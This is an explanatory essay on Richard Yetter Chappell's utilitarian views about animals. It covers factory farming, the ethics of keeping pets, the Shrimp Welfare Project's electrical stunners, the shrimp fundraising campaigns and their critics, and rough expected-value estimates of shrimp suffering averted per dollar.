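# Richard Yetter Chappell on Animal Welfare, Shrimp and Insects

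## Who is Richard Yetter Chappell, and what does he think animals are owed?

Richard Yetter Chappell is a utilitarian philosopher and associate professor at the University of Miami. He writes mostly about ethical theory, but in some blog posts he argues that animals matter morally, that helping farmed shrimp is a serious use of charitable money, and that uncertainty about what an animal feels does not justify giving it no moral weight.

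Chappell earned his doctorate at Princeton in 2012 and taught at Bowling Green and York before joining the University of Miami. One of his professors at Princeton was Peter Singer, whose 1975 book *Animal Liberation* did much to start the modern animal movement. Chappell still regards Singer as a mentor. He blogged at *Philosophy, et cetera* from 2004 to 2022, then moved to *Good Thoughts*, which he announced in *New substack on utilitarian ethics* (2022). He also wrote *An Introduction to Utilitarianism*, a free online textbook, with Darius Meissner and William MacAskill.

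### Utilitarianism and beneficentrism

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone's well-being equally. Critics usually object that the theory has no deontic constraints, which are rules against acts like killing or deceiving that hold even when breaking them would do more good. They also object that it is very demanding, since there is nearly always more good a person could do. Chappell defends the theory. For instance, his textbook chapter *The abusability objection* (2023) addresses the worry that mistaken appeals to the greater good may lead people to do horrific things. But little of what he says about animals depends on accepting the whole theory.

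It needs a weaker claim, beneficentrism, which he named in a December post on Philosophy, et cetera (2021). This is the view that "promoting the general welfare is deeply important". *Beneficentrism* (2022), the version on Good Thoughts, adds that promoting it should be among a person's central life projects. Someone can accept this and still believe in deontic constraints, or in values other than welfare. The journalist Matt Yglesias took up the idea for that reason, in remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Matt Yglesias on morality* (2025). Yglesias thinks it deals with 95 percent of the difficulties people have with utilitarianism, because it lets them take special care of friends, family and fellow citizens so long as they also do something substantial for everyone else.

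The practical side of this is effective altruism, the project of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with the resources one gives. Chappell's standard example is giving 10 percent of one's income to the most effective charities. In March 2021, again on Philosophy, et cetera, he disputed a claim on the American Philosophical Association's blog that effective altruism is inherently utilitarian.

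A person could accept all of that and apply it only to human beings. To include animals, Chappell needs a further premise about whose welfare counts as part of the general welfare. Like Singer, he holds that sentient animals are moral patients, meaning that their interests count morally for their own sake. A being is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Speciesism is giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Moral weight is how much a given amount of one species' suffering counts compared with the same amount of human suffering. Someone who rejects speciesism will give equal pains equal weight, but a shrimp may still turn out to feel far less than a person does, or nothing at all.

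### Factory farming

Chappell's starting point is that any reasonable moral view will condemn factory farming as "a moral abomination", because it amounts to torturing animals to make their products cheaper. He writes this in his *Review of Animal Liberation Now* (2023), which discusses Singer's rewritten version of his 1975 book. The review describes meat chickens bred to be so heavy that walking hurts them. When the birds sit down to avoid the pain, the ammonia in their litter can burn them. Farmers keep the parent birds hungry so that they stay light enough to mate. Dairy cows bellow for days after farmers take their calves. Singer cites a Sentience Institute estimate that over 99.9 percent of American meat chickens, 98.3 percent of pigs and 70.4 percent of cows live on factory farms.

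The choice, then, is between an animal's suffering over most of its life and a lower price for meat. The suffering outweighs the lower price even for someone who discounts the animal's pain quite steeply. Chappell agrees, treating the rejection of speciesism as philosophically interesting but inessential to the book's practical conclusions.

He is less sure about speciesism itself. Singer's principle allows that a typical human life is worth more than a chicken's, since a being with plans loses something in death that a being without plans doesn't have. Some humans with cognitive disabilities also lack such plans, yet Chappell finds it hard to dismiss the feeling that farming them would be worse than farming pigs. He suggests that a morality protecting every human may be the best one to teach, even if it is not strictly true. He also imagines a pill that would give anyone who took it typical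 human intelligence. We seem to have more reason to give it to a human with a chicken's capacities than to a chicken, and he says that if this judgment is speciesist, then perhaps speciesism is not always unreasonable.

Chappell expects welfare legislation to do more against factory farming than individual shopping choices. He eats meat himself and would like it to become a luxury good. Many animal advocates would disagree with him, because people would still produce and buy meat.

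### Should there be pets?

Chappell thinks a good animal life is worth having and makes the world better. When a reader of the review objected to raising even happy animals for slaughter, he replied that you don't help someone by preventing them from having an overall happy life. Singer once dismissed this argument as nonsense because he thought nobody can benefit a being that doesn't exist. Chappell reports that Singer is now less certain. Most people agree that conceiving a child who will have a short and painful life harms the child. If that is possible, it is hard to explain why conceiving a happy child could not be a benefit.

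The disagreement is easiest to see with pets, because nobody needs to kill them. In a 2016 essay in the magazine Aeon, Gary Francione and Anna Charlton, law professors at Rutgers who live with six rescued dogs, argued that pets should not exist. They hold that a right protects an interest whatever the consequences, and that the basic animal right is the right not to be property. An owner may value property at close to nothing, so although the law lets people treat a dog as family, it also lets them take a healthy dog to a shelter that will kill it.

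Francione and Charlton think that even if every owner treated animals as well as the two of them do, it would not be enough. Unlike a child, they argue, a domesticated animal never outgrows its dependence, and people have bred it to be compliant, often with traits that harm it. They call such animals slaves, even when the master is benevolent. They conclude that people should care for the domesticated animals now alive and breed no more.

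Chappell first answered them in *Pets and Slavery* (2016). He argued that slavery is so bad because it goes drastically against the interests of the enslaved. Even a hypothetical contented slave would lose something, because a rationally autonomous being has an interest in developing and using that autonomy. Dogs lack the capacity for rational autonomy, so dependence on humans can't stunt it. He also argued that rights must correspond to interests, and that a right against human guardianship would not benefit a dog, since its only effect would be to ensure that the dog didn't exist. He compared such a right to a human right not to be exposed to oxygen.

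He returned to the subject in *Don't Void Your Pets* (2025), where he also responds to the philosopher Richard Healey. Healey objects to the power people hold over pets, and gives the example of a dog tied to a lamppost. Chappell answers that this power is justified if domesticated life is good for the animal overall and is also the best life realistically available to it. He thinks both are true of many animals, and says he would much rather be reincarnated as a well-kept companion than as a starving stray, even if he were sometimes tied to a lamppost. In his view, the deeper mistake is to add up the wrongs in a life while ignoring what is good in it, until non-existence begins to seem ideal.

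An abolitionist's first reply is to name the interest that Chappell says is missing. LSE's *Pets and power* argues that the interest is in not being exposed to harm. Pets depend on someone who has discretionary control over everything they need, and there is a general objection to putting anyone at such risk without good reason. A dog plainly doesn't need a capacity for rational autonomy to have an interest in not being abandoned. I think this is a good argument against the present law of ownership. It is weaker against the reformed world that Francione and Charlton themselves imagine, where the law has removed most of the risk and they still want no more dogs.

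The abolitionist's second reply is that refusing to breed a dog doesn't wrong or deprive anyone, because no dog exists to miss out. A commenter on the 2016 post made the related point that a merely possible animal has no interest in being born, though a living one may have an interest in going on living. Chappell needs the opposite view, or at least the view that a happy life adds value to the world even if its absence harms nobody. Much of the dispute depends on whether either view is right, and the oxygen comparison doesn't settle that.

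Readers of the 2025 post made a third, more practical reply on the Effective Altruism Forum. Henry Stanley doubted that pets' lives are clearly good, citing surgery, boredom, confinement and health problems caused by breeding, and thought rabbits' lives were probably bad overall. Another reader, JoA, pointed out that the trade that supplies well-loved dogs also produces puppy mills and strays. Chappell answered that he had been attacking a different claim, that pets ought not to exist *even if* their lives are good. That is a fair answer, but his own first condition is an empirical claim for which he offers no data, and JoA is right that the existing pet industry involves trade-offs between animals that the case of a single contented cat does not.

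Asked whether he would support farms where animals have sufficiently good lives, Chappell said that in principle he would. He worries that accepting such farms might make people take animals' interests less seriously, but considers this an open question. He also notes that the same logic would permit humanely farming extra humans for their organs, and he thinks our revulsion at that idea is worth keeping because it guards against real atrocities.

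### How farmed shrimp live and die

Few farmed animals come close to that standard, and the most numerous farmed animals are shrimp. About 230 billion are alive on farms at any time, according to Elisa Autric's 2025 survey of the field, *The shrimp welfare landscape (1/2)*. Farms slaughter about 440 billion a year. The yearly figure is larger because the shrimp live for only about six months on average, at most. The true average must be shorter, since about half die before slaughter age, according to Rethink Priorities' *Strategies for helping farmed shrimp*. Annual slaughter could reach nearly 762 billion by 2033. Fishing fleets kill far more, perhaps 25 trillion wild shrimp a year, with a range of 6.5 to 66 trillion.

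Workers usually kill farmed shrimp by leaving them to suffocate in air or by putting them in a slurry of ice and water. Krzysztof Wojtas of the Shrimp Welfare Project, a British charity, told SeafoodSource that suffocation can take many minutes and potentially hours (*UK nonprofit ensuring viability of shrimp welfare commitments through electrical stunner agreements*). Ice slurry is meant to be quicker, but the charity has found facilities running it at up to 17°C, which is too warm to help the shrimp.

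An electrical stunner passes a current through shrimp to make them unconscious before slaughter. The current does not necessarily kill them, so an effective slurry or some other method has to kill them before they wake. *Shrimp Welfare Project's 100B ambition*, the charity's plan from late 2025, acknowledges that badly handled shrimp can recover and feel pain, and that carrying them to the machine in a net creates other risks. The charity's earlier *Shrimp Welfare Report* expressed only medium confidence that stunning reduces suffering compared with current practice. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Shrimp Welfare Project*, an outside assessment from 2025, recommends the charity to donors but notes a small risk that stunning makes things worse.

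The charity provides the machines free, on terms it describes in its *Humane Slaughter Initiative*. A producer commits to stunning a minimum of about 1,900 tonnes of shrimp a year, depending on the model, and pays freight and import duties. The charity buys the stunner, trains the staff and keeps ownership, so it can take the machine back if the producer misses the agreed volume or lets welfare standards fall. Seafood buyers agree to favour producers who stun. Animal Charity Evaluators gives the yearly minimum as 120 million animals, so 1,900 tonnes works out at about 16 grams a shrimp.

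*Major milestone for humane slaughter* (2025) announced the programme's 21st agreement in September 2025. By the end of that year the charity had 24 agreements, which it expected to reach about 4.5 billion shrimp a year. It has since signed its 30th and now counts more than 30 producers as partners. All 11 major British supermarkets have made shrimp welfare commitments with target dates.

However, when Animal Charity Evaluators assessed the charity, it had deployed only eight of the 17 stunners agreed. The expected 4.5 billion shrimp are about 1 percent of the farmed shrimp killed each year, although Autric reports that the first 20 partner companies produce around a tenth of the world's supply. Current funding covers one machine per producer, which partly explains the gap. A stunner also changes only how a shrimp dies. If shrimp feel pain, which remains uncertain, much of it comes earlier,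 from crowding, dirty water and lack of oxygen.

Chappell has written much more about shrimp than about insects, so a reader has to work out most of his position on insects from what he says about shrimp and about uncertainty in general. The posts discussed so far are these:

- 12 September 2016: *Pets and Slavery*
- 30 March 2021: *Is Effective Altruism "Inherently Utilitarian"?*
- 3 December 2021: *Beneficentrism*, on Philosophy, et cetera
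- 8 May 2022: *Beneficentrism*, on Good Thoughts
- 23 May 2023: *Review of Animal Liberation Now*
- 3 May 2025: *Don't Void Your Pets*

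## Does ridicule count against helping shrimp?

In November 2024 a few bloggers began asking readers to donate to the Shrimp Welfare Project. The best-known post was by Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and argued that the project was the best charity in the world. The bloggers raised over $20,000, according to *International Shrimp Welfare Day 2025* (2025), the sign-up form for the following year's drive. Alex Wennerberg, in *Who Cares About the Shrimp?*, credits Adelstein with helping raise $15,000. Chappell gave $1,000 after reading Adelstein.

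The organisers also wrote that the 2024 money would help to stun hundreds of millions of shrimp. At their rate of 1,100 to 2,100 shrimp per dollar per year, $20,000 pays for stunning 22 to 42 million a year, so reaching 200 million would take about five to nine years of stunning.

FarmKind, a donation platform that works against factory farming, turned the idea into an organised event, International Shrimpact Day, which ran from 25 November to 2 December 2025. The target was $100,000, according to FarmKind's *International Shrimpact Day*, and a donor put up $50,000 to match gifts. In its call for writers, *International Shrimpact Day Fundraiser* (2025), FarmKind promised a 20 percent bonus on each gift while funds lasted. Donors entered the code of the blogger who had persuaded them, and a leaderboard ranked the bloggers.

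These are small sums for the charity, which had revenue of $2.9 million in 2024, according to Animal Charity Evaluators. The 2024 drive raised less than 1 percent of that, and $100,000 would be about 3.4 percent. The publicity, much of which was mockery, may matter more than the money.

The mockery started well before the 2025 campaign. FarmKind's *About International Shrimpact Day* (2025) lists posts with titles like "Nobody Cares About Shrimp" and "Death to Shrimp", part of a year-long argument some called the Shrimp Wars. FarmKind played along by staging a mock war with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty and was running its own fundraiser that week. More than 30 writers signed up to support the shrimp side and about ten to support the human side. The technology writer Mike Solana joined in the trolling, and one commenter said nothing had done more to turn them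 against effective altruists.

### Lyman Stone's case against shrimp

FarmKind scheduled a debate between the philosopher Jeff Sebo and Lyman Stone, a demographer who campaigns for higher birth rates, with Peter Singer as moderator. FarmKind called Stone the loudest anti-shrimp voice on Substack. Earlier that year, Stone had argued in *Three More Reasons Shrimp Must Die* that nobody can consistently value both animals and humans.

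Stone assigns a value of zero to a wild animal's life, between −0.2 and +0.2 to a traditionally farmed animal's life, and −1 to a factory-farmed animal's life. Since 1800, people have come to eat more animal protein, with more of it coming from small animals and factory farms. Stone calculates that the resulting loss in animal welfare cancels half of the gain in human welfare over that time, and he thinks the loss of wildlife could cancel the rest. On these numbers, a consistent advocate should be willing to give up half of global GDP to return animal suffering to its 1800 level, and should see a compelling argument for sterilising people by force. Stone considers this insane and rejects the idea that animals have interests at all. Since most advocates don't call for sterilisation, he concludes that they don't believe their own arithmetic.

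Stone chose the values, and different values would give a different answer. But his conclusion wouldn't follow even if the sum were right. If factory farming has cancelled half of human progress, that is a reason to end factory farming, which people could do while keeping their medicine, wages and children. One of Stone's readers compared his argument to saying that because fossil fuels powered past progress, we should burn them indefinitely. Someone who accepts beneficentrism can also accept a rule against forced sterilisation, whatever the result of the sum.

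A better argument, close to Stone's, is what animal advocates call the meat-eater problem. A charity that saves a child's life or makes a poor family richer will usually increase how much meat people eat. Anyone who gives farmed animals much weight has to subtract that harm from the charity's benefits, and with a high enough weight the charity could do more harm than good. Most advocates find this conclusion appalling. They can point out that very poor people eat little meat and that a donor can support both human and animal charities, but neither answer fully solves the problem. Chappell doesn't discuss it in either of the posts this section is about, though a reader, CB, asked him the related question of whether preventing human extinction would let factory farming continue.

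Stone's other argument is that charity is rivalrous, meaning that a dollar spent on shrimp can't go to malaria relief. He is right that donors have to compare. FarmKind thought its contest with GiveDirectly would help both charities because each side's readers would discover the other. They may have, but each dollar still goes to only one charity. Stone also says that helping humans is obviously the better use of the money, but this is obvious only to someone who already thinks shrimp count for almost nothing.

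Stone prefers cage-free eggs because he thinks animals are "moral schools". In his view they have no interests of their own, but how people treat them affects how people treat each other, much as children learn about rights from dolls. He doubts that giving a shrimp an electric shock teaches anyone humanity, and suggests buying wild-caught shrimp instead. That would do little for the shrimp if they can feel pain, because those caught in trawl nets suffocate too.

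### Wayne Hsiung's case for going further

Wayne Hsiung, an animal-rights activist who co-founded Direct Action Everywhere, wrote during the 2025 shrimp campaign that it might be the worst publicity move in the history of animal rights. He was partly joking. He believes shrimp feel pain, gave $100 himself, and asked his readers to donate. His real complaint was that the campaigners were not ambitious enough.

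He thinks that movements often focus on a small part of a problem and neglect the rest. The shrimp campaign concentrated on slaughter and on eyestalk ablation, in which hatcheries crush or cut off a female's eyestalk so that she produces eggs sooner. It said much less about the rest of a farmed shrimp's life, or about wild shrimp. Hsiung worries that small reforms draw attention away from ways of abolishing the industry, and may even entrench it.

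Hsiung also thinks a campaign about pain leaves out joy. As a child he kept brine shrimp, sold as Sea Monkeys, and one day saw them all gather in the sunlit half of the tank. His father, a molecular biologist, told him the light felt good to them. Hsiung adds that people willingly endure pain for something they find meaningful, and he wonders whether shrimp have anything similar. The shrimp's behaviour is poor evidence of joy, since many simple animals move towards light by reflex, and Hsiung himself says nobody can be sure.

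Wennerberg makes a related point that doesn't rely on shrimp feeling joy. An orca in a small tank has lost the surroundings that suit its senses and habits, and this seems bad for it in a way that counting hours of pain would miss. A shrimp on a well-run farm might have lost something too, though it is harder to say what. For this reason, someone might accept every claim about stunning and still think the campaign had too narrow an idea of what is good for an animal.

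The evidence on publicity is thin. Hsiung points to the trolling, but FarmKind says the 2024 posts brought in tens of thousands of dollars and led to a segment on *The Daily Show*. Wennerberg thinks the segment made the idea seem reasonable once viewers had heard the whole pitch. None of this shows how many people came to care more about shrimp and how many came to care less.

### Why good causes can sound odd

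Chappell had already responded to this kind of mockery during the first fundraiser. In *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)*, Chappell (2024) argues that few people are open to doing good wherever they can do the most of it, so those who are should expect the "lowest-hanging fruit" to be causes that sound unappealing. He considers giving only to conventionally appealing causes strong evidence that someone isn't seriously trying to do the most impartial good.

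When a cause is appealing, donors fund its cheapest and most useful projects first, so the next donor's money does less. Nobody has done this for a cause that people laugh at, so its best projects may still be unfunded. Shrimp welfare fits this pattern. Andrés Jiménez Zorrilla, who co-founded the Shrimp Welfare Project, has said that at most one or two people in the world were working on the problem before.

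This is a good reason to look at odd causes, but it isn't a reason to think that any particular odd cause is good. Suppose there are 1,000 odd causes, ten of them excellent, and 100 popular causes, one of which still has excellent projects to fund. A donor who refuses to consider odd causes will miss ten of the eleven excellent ones. Yet an odd cause picked at random has a 1 percent chance of being excellent, the same as a popular one. Most odd causes are neglected because they deserve to be. To show that shrimp welfare is an exception, Chappell needs evidence about shrimp and about the charity. Animal Charity Evaluators' judgment that the charity could make good use of $3.6 million a year in 2026 and 2027 is the right sort of evidence.

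His claim about donors' motives is also too strong. A person might give only to charities backed by randomised trials because they have looked at the alternatives and don't trust the estimates. A reader called titotal defended roughly this preference in the comments, and Chappell agreed that discounting for weak evidence can be reasonable. He also says it is fine to prefer the charities recommended by GiveWell, which mostly help people in poor countries, so long as one doesn't dismiss the other causes. So the evidence of bad faith is a donor's refusal to consider the alternatives.

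Another reader, JWS, argued that ridicule deserves some notice because people with all-embracing philosophies that promise enormous benefits have a bad record, and the public may be right to be suspicious of them. Chappell replied that a view can be socially extreme without being epistemically extreme, meaning that it can sound strange without requiring anyone to be unreasonably confident of anything. This seems right about shrimp. The suspicion is a good reason to check the numbers carefully, but it applies most strongly to someone who wants to break ordinary moral rules for the sake of the cause, which donating to pay for a stunner doesn't do.

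### Why people mock do-gooders

Seven months later, Chappell (2025) wrote about people who mock these causes. *The Moral Gadfly's Double-Bind* describes someone who believes an atrocity is going on all around them. They can't happily ignore it, but even their gentlest invitation to do more good is likely to feel like an attack to others.

He takes his explanation from Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside. In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, Schwitzgebel (2019) argued that most people look at how their peers behave and aim to be about as good, rather than trying to be good by any fixed standard. In *The Collusion Toward Moral Mediocrity*, Schwitzgebel uses this to explain why people are hostile to vegetarians and to those who give away much of their income.

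Suppose a group of friends all eat factory-farmed meat, and each feels fine about it because the others do it too. Then one of them stops. The group's average behavior is now slightly better, so the rest look a little worse to each other and to themselves. They could stop eating meat as well, but they would have to give up something they enjoy. It is much easier to decide that the vegetarian is smug, or that vegetarianism does no good. Schwitzgebel compares them to a student who wants only a B-minus on a class curve and resents classmates who start working harder. He doesn't think people reason this way consciously.

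There is some experimental support. In one study reported in *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2011), researchers asked people to rate vegetarians and to imagine how vegetarians would judge meat-eaters' morals. Participants rated vegetarians lower if they had imagined the judgment first. This shows that people resent feeling judged. Schwitzgebel's claim goes further, because a vegetarian who judged nobody would still raise the average.

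His account fits vegetarians better than it fits shrimp donors. He predicts that people will mostly attack their peers, which fits bloggers mocking other bloggers well enough. But he also predicts that critics will do this only where they might be expected to make a similar sacrifice, and the shrimp campaigners were asking for a few dollars, with no change of diet. Much of the laughter was probably disbelief. Jiménez Zorrilla, who later left private equity to run a shrimp charity, recalls in *Yes, Shrimp Matter* that when he first read a proposal for one, he thought effective altruists had "gone mad".

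Chappell calls hostility to do-gooders vicious because he thinks a minimally decent person may decline to do good when it requires a sacrifice, but shouldn't get in the way of those who are doing it. Someone who undermines an effort to make the world better, without adequate reason or excuse, falls below neutral, to a D-minus on Schwitzgebel's scale. Chappell accepts that most people have mixed motives. Part of a person may welcome a push to give more, while another part wants only to avoid looking unusually bad. He is willing to put social pressure on that second part, provided that the best reasons support what he asks for and that he stays open to objections.

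Chappell adds in a footnote that many activists seem to him deeply misguided, with remedies that do more harm than the problems they target, but that critics should argue this on the merits and not dismiss activists for being morally ambitious. Critics deserve the same treatment. Stone may enjoy provoking people, and he cheerfully admits that posts about animals bring him subscribers, but he also gives reasons, and nobody can fairly call his opposition vicious before answering them. Stone himself fails to argue on the merits when he calls shrimp advocates con men. He speculates, without offering evidence, that the makers of stunners may be funding the charity to create a captive market.

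### Who should mind public opinion?

Chappell ends the post with the question about publicity that Hsiung would later raise. He quotes Sarah McBride, a Democratic member of the US Congress, who told the journalist Ezra Klein that reformers should be ahead of public opinion but "within arm's reach" of it. Chappell thinks this is good advice for politicians and activists. At least near an election, they should talk most about their popular positions and least about their unpopular ones. He thinks intellectuals should instead work out what is true, however far it is from public opinion, and explain it as accessibly as they can without lying or manipulating anyone.

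The Shrimp Welfare Project already acts much as Chappell thinks a political actor should. Adelstein has written that a dollar given to the charity prevents as much agony each year as anaesthetising 46.5 humans before they suffocate. The charity itself avoids such comparisons, and its director of communications, Robin Goist, told Wennerberg that equating some number of shrimp with a human life "just intuitively does not feel or sound good".

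But FarmKind asked the intellectuals to do the fundraising. A philosopher who writes a post for a donation drive is trying both to say what is true and to win people over, and Chappell's November 2024 post opens by inviting readers to give. He rules out deception but doesn't say whether such a writer should leave out a comparison that is true but off-putting. When a reader asked how to turn his ideas into a social media strategy for groups like Mercy For Animals, he invited suggestions.

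Hsiung also wants advocates to demand more, which is hard to do while staying close to public opinion. Other advocates share his frustration. Alistair Currie, commenting on *EA Should Invest in Animal Liberation and Diet Change Advocacy*, complained that effective altruism had pushed the movement so far towards welfare reform that it was "scared to say its own name". Chappell advises advocates to welcome incremental improvements. This is sensible if stunners lead people to take shrimp more seriously, but bad advice if stunners make people comfortable with shrimp farming, as Hsiung fears, and neither Chappell nor Hsiung has evidence about which will happen.

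They disagree less about joy, since Chappell also thinks that a good animal life is worth having. A stunner can't give a shrimp a good life, but Chappell could fairly reply that donors know how to make a shrimp's death less painful, and that nobody yet knows what a good life for a shrimp would be.

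## How should shrimp and insects be counted when nobody knows what they feel?

In *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)*, Chappell argues for comparing shrimp with humans using rough numbers. Some people refuse to do this because such different things can't be precisely measured. But donors have to choose between causes, and choosing sensibly on a large scale requires at least rough estimates of how much good each would do. Chappell thinks people who won't put a number on shrimp suffering will go by their feelings instead. Few people have strong feelings about shrimp, so the shrimp get nothing. In practice, this gives them a weight of exactly zero, which is probably further from the truth than a careful guess.

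He calls the mistake Ostrich Thinking, the idea that it is better to ignore a question than to answer it imperfectly. Not everyone who gives elsewhere makes this mistake. Choosing malaria nets shows only that a donor values helping shrimp less than providing nets. The donor treats shrimp as worth nothing only if they would still refuse to give when a dollar helped a million shrimp.

Chappell thinks a common form of Ostrich Thinking combines two errors. One is rational satisficing, the view that there is no reason to do more good once you have found a good enough option. The other is certainty bias, which would lead someone to prefer a guaranteed 10 hours of relief to a 10 percent chance of 1,000 hours, although the gamble yields 100 hours on average. A donor who makes both errors will pick a charity with solid evidence behind it and stop looking.

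Chappell thinks such donors are overconfident, although they usually see themselves as cautious. To be confident that a conventional charity does more good, they must give almost no credence to any model on which shrimp welfare does vastly more. He thinks it is more modest to spread credence over many models. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), Chappell applies the same idea to longtermism. He argues that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, unless an opposite possibility cancels it out.

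In *Good Judgment with Numbers* (2024), Chappell argues that people can use calculations without following them blindly. If a calculation seems to favour murder or theft, he thinks it most likely contains a mistake. He also approves of GiveWell's practice of moving weakly supported estimates towards the average, much as a sensible diner would discount a five-star rating based on a single review.

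### Where the 500 hours come from

Chappell says that a dollar given to the Shrimp Welfare Project averts about 500 hours of severe suffering. He doesn't show his calculation, but it likely comes from *The Best Charity Isn't What You Think*, the post by Adelstein that inspired his gift. Adelstein says that each dollar spares about 1,500 shrimp a year from a 20-minute death in ice, which adds up to 30,000 minutes, or 500 hours. Chappell adds in a footnote that the total may be nearer 5,000 hours if a stunner lasts ten years. The higher figure is right only if the producer wouldn't have bought a stunner anyway.

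The charity published the earlier figure of 1,500 or more in *Two Years of Shrimp Welfare Project*. Its current estimate, in *(Shr)Impact*, is 1,400, with a range of 950 to 1,900. At 20 minutes each, that range equals 317 to 633 hours. These are projections based on the volumes that producers have agreed to stun. The charity now has 37 agreements and has installed 22 stunners, which cover about 63 percent of the promised tonnage. It is still developing ways to verify how much producers use them.

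A critic's figures lead to a similar result. In *Contra Shrimp Welfare*, Zilgalvis estimates that a stunner costs $70,000, plus $50,000 to distribute. If it stuns the minimum of 120 million shrimp a year, that is 1,000 shrimp per dollar per year, or 333 hours.

### What would a dollar be worth?

Let *p* be the probability a donor assigns to shrimp being able to suffer, and let *w* be the moral weight of their suffering if they can. A dollar then does as much good as preventing 500 × *p* × *w* hours of human suffering. The inputs below are illustrative.

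| *p* | *w* | *p* × *w* | Human-equivalent hours per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

A human charity that does *h* hours' worth of good per dollar is equally cost-effective when *p* × *w* = *h*/500. If *h* is 5, this means *p* × *w* = 0.01.

It is hard to say what *h* should be, because the best human charities mostly save lives, and comparing that with preventing suffering requires an exchange rate between the two. This rate matters as much as anything about shrimp. Suppose $5,000 saves a child who then lives for 60 years, which is about 105 hours of life per dollar. If an hour of severe suffering is only as bad as an hour of ordinary life is good, *h* is 105 and the shrimp charity needs a product of 0.21 to match the human charity. If the suffering is ten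 times as bad, the required product falls to 0.021, and if it is a hundred times as bad, to about 0.002.

A donor can prefer the human charity without holding any extreme credence. If a donor accepts the tenfold rate and sets *p* at 0.2 and *w* at 0.05, the human charity does about twice as much good per dollar, 10.5 hours against 5. But Chappell could fairly ask why the donor is so sure of *w*. Suppose the donor allows a 10 percent chance that *w* is 1, meaning that shrimp suffer as intensely as people do if they suffer at all. The average *w* rises to 0.145, and a dollar to the shrimp charity is then worth 14.5 hours, more than the human charity's 10.5. An overall chance of only 2 percent that shrimp suffer as intensely as people do is enough to reverse the comparison.

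Some critics' arguments work only if *p* × *w* is near zero. Zilgalvis thinks a stunner might reduce suffering about as much as making the carts in one Walmart less squeaky for 20 minutes a year, or might not reduce it at all. If 100 shoppers hear the squeaking, quieter carts would spare them a total of 33 hours of mild annoyance. A stunner affects 40 million hours of dying. Even if the annoyance were as bad as suffocating, *p* × *w* would have to be less than one in a million for the comparison to hold.

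### Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges

Most people who want less arbitrary inputs use the welfare range estimates from Rethink Priorities, a research group that compared 11 farmed species. An animal's welfare range is the gap between the best and worst experiences it can have, expressed here as a fraction of the human gap. The researchers assumed that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter to welfare, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally in any species. Nobody can directly measure how intensely an animal feels, so they searched the literature for evidence of over 100 traits that might correlate with intensity, such as complex learning and decision-making. They then used the results in several models and ran simulations to produce a spread of estimates.

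For shrimp, the median is 0.031, with a 5th percentile of 0 and a 95th percentile of 1.149. For black soldier flies, which farmers raise for feed, the median is 0.013 and the same percentiles are 0 and 0.196. The researchers had already discounted these figures for the chance that the animal isn't sentient, so they represent *p* × *w*. Multiplying them by *p* again would apply that discount twice.

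At the shrimp median, a dollar is worth 15.5 human-equivalent hours, but expected value depends on the mean, which is much higher. Adelstein explains why with an example. If shrimp had a 51 percent chance of feeling nothing and a 49 percent chance of suffering greatly, the median would be zero, though the expected suffering would be large. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* reproduces a closely related version of the estimates, with means of 0.19 for shrimp and 0.044 for black soldier flies. At that shrimp mean, a dollar is worth 95 human-equivalent hours.

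Adelstein is right about the mathematics, but the mean depends heavily on the upper end of the range, where shrimp can feel more than humans. The upper end is that high partly because Rethink Priorities adjusted for how fast animals experience time, using a measure of how quickly a light can flicker before it looks steady. Some animals score higher than humans on this measure, but the researchers gave only about 40 percent credence to the idea that it roughly tracks the speed of experience. A welfare range also describes extremes, so applying it to all 500 hours treats suffocation in ice as close to the worst thing a shrimp can feel, and the result would halve if suffocation were only half as bad as that.

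Bob Fischer, who led the project, shares some of these doubts. In a comment on *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, he wrote that the team is sceptical of its own precise numbers, encourages people to use orders of magnitude, and now stands behind only the estimates in its later book. The book's means are higher, at 0.27 for shrimp and 0.073 for black soldier flies. It is therefore normal for reasonable estimates to differ tenfold.

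### The evidence from farmed shrimp

Farmed shrimp are usually whiteleg shrimp, *Penaeus vannamei*, which made up 86 percent of shrimp production in 2024. Nearly all the evidence for pain in decapods, the group that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimp, comes from other species. In 2021 the philosopher Jonathan Birch led a review for the British government that used eight criteria, such as whether an animal has nerve cells that detect damage and whether it will put up with a harmful stimulus to get something it wants. His team found strong evidence in crabs and very little in the whiteleg's family. They recommended protecting all decapods anyway, partly because a law that covered only some shrimp would cause confusion.

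The most direct finding is that eyestalk ablation makes whiteleg shrimp swim erratically and flick their tails, and that they do this less if workers first apply a local anaesthetic. This is what one would expect if the cut hurts, but the anaesthetic may simply make the shrimp less responsive.

In 2026 critics argued that shrimp advocates based their confidence on evidence from crabs and lobsters. They pointed out that some brain regions that combine information in other decapods are very small in whiteleg shrimp. Fischer replied that small structures can work well, and that with so little data on whitelegs, related species are one of the few sources of evidence available. He wouldn't assume that shrimp had lost a capacity crabs have without a reason to think so. This seems a good reason to keep *p* well above zero, though it doesn't justify a high figure. Rethink Priorities itself says only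 that there is no good argument for a credence below 1 percent for the invertebrates it studied.

The 20-minute figure is also disputed. A 2026 review by Blary, Reverchon-Billot and colleagues, *Towards 'humane' shrimp slaughter*, found only three research articles and one manufacturer's report with experiments on whiteleg shrimp. The most useful is from the University of Stirling, where researchers recorded the brain activity of 31 shrimp and treated a fall below 10 percent of the normal level as a loss of sensibility. In ice slurry alone, shrimp took four minutes to reach that point at −2.5°C and nine minutes at 0°C. At 2.5 to 5°C, four of the five shrimp took 28 minutes and the fifth never reached it. According to Wojtas, of the Shrimp Welfare Project, effectively stunned shrimp reached it after three minutes in the ice.

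If a shrimp suffers until it reaches the 10 percent level, stunning spares it one minute of suffering compared with the coldest slurry, six minutes compared with slurry at 0°C, and 25 minutes compared with the warmest slurry. At 1,500 shrimp per dollar, that is 25, 150 or 625 hours per dollar. Chappell's figure is reasonable if farms use mild slurry and far too high if they use very cold slurry.

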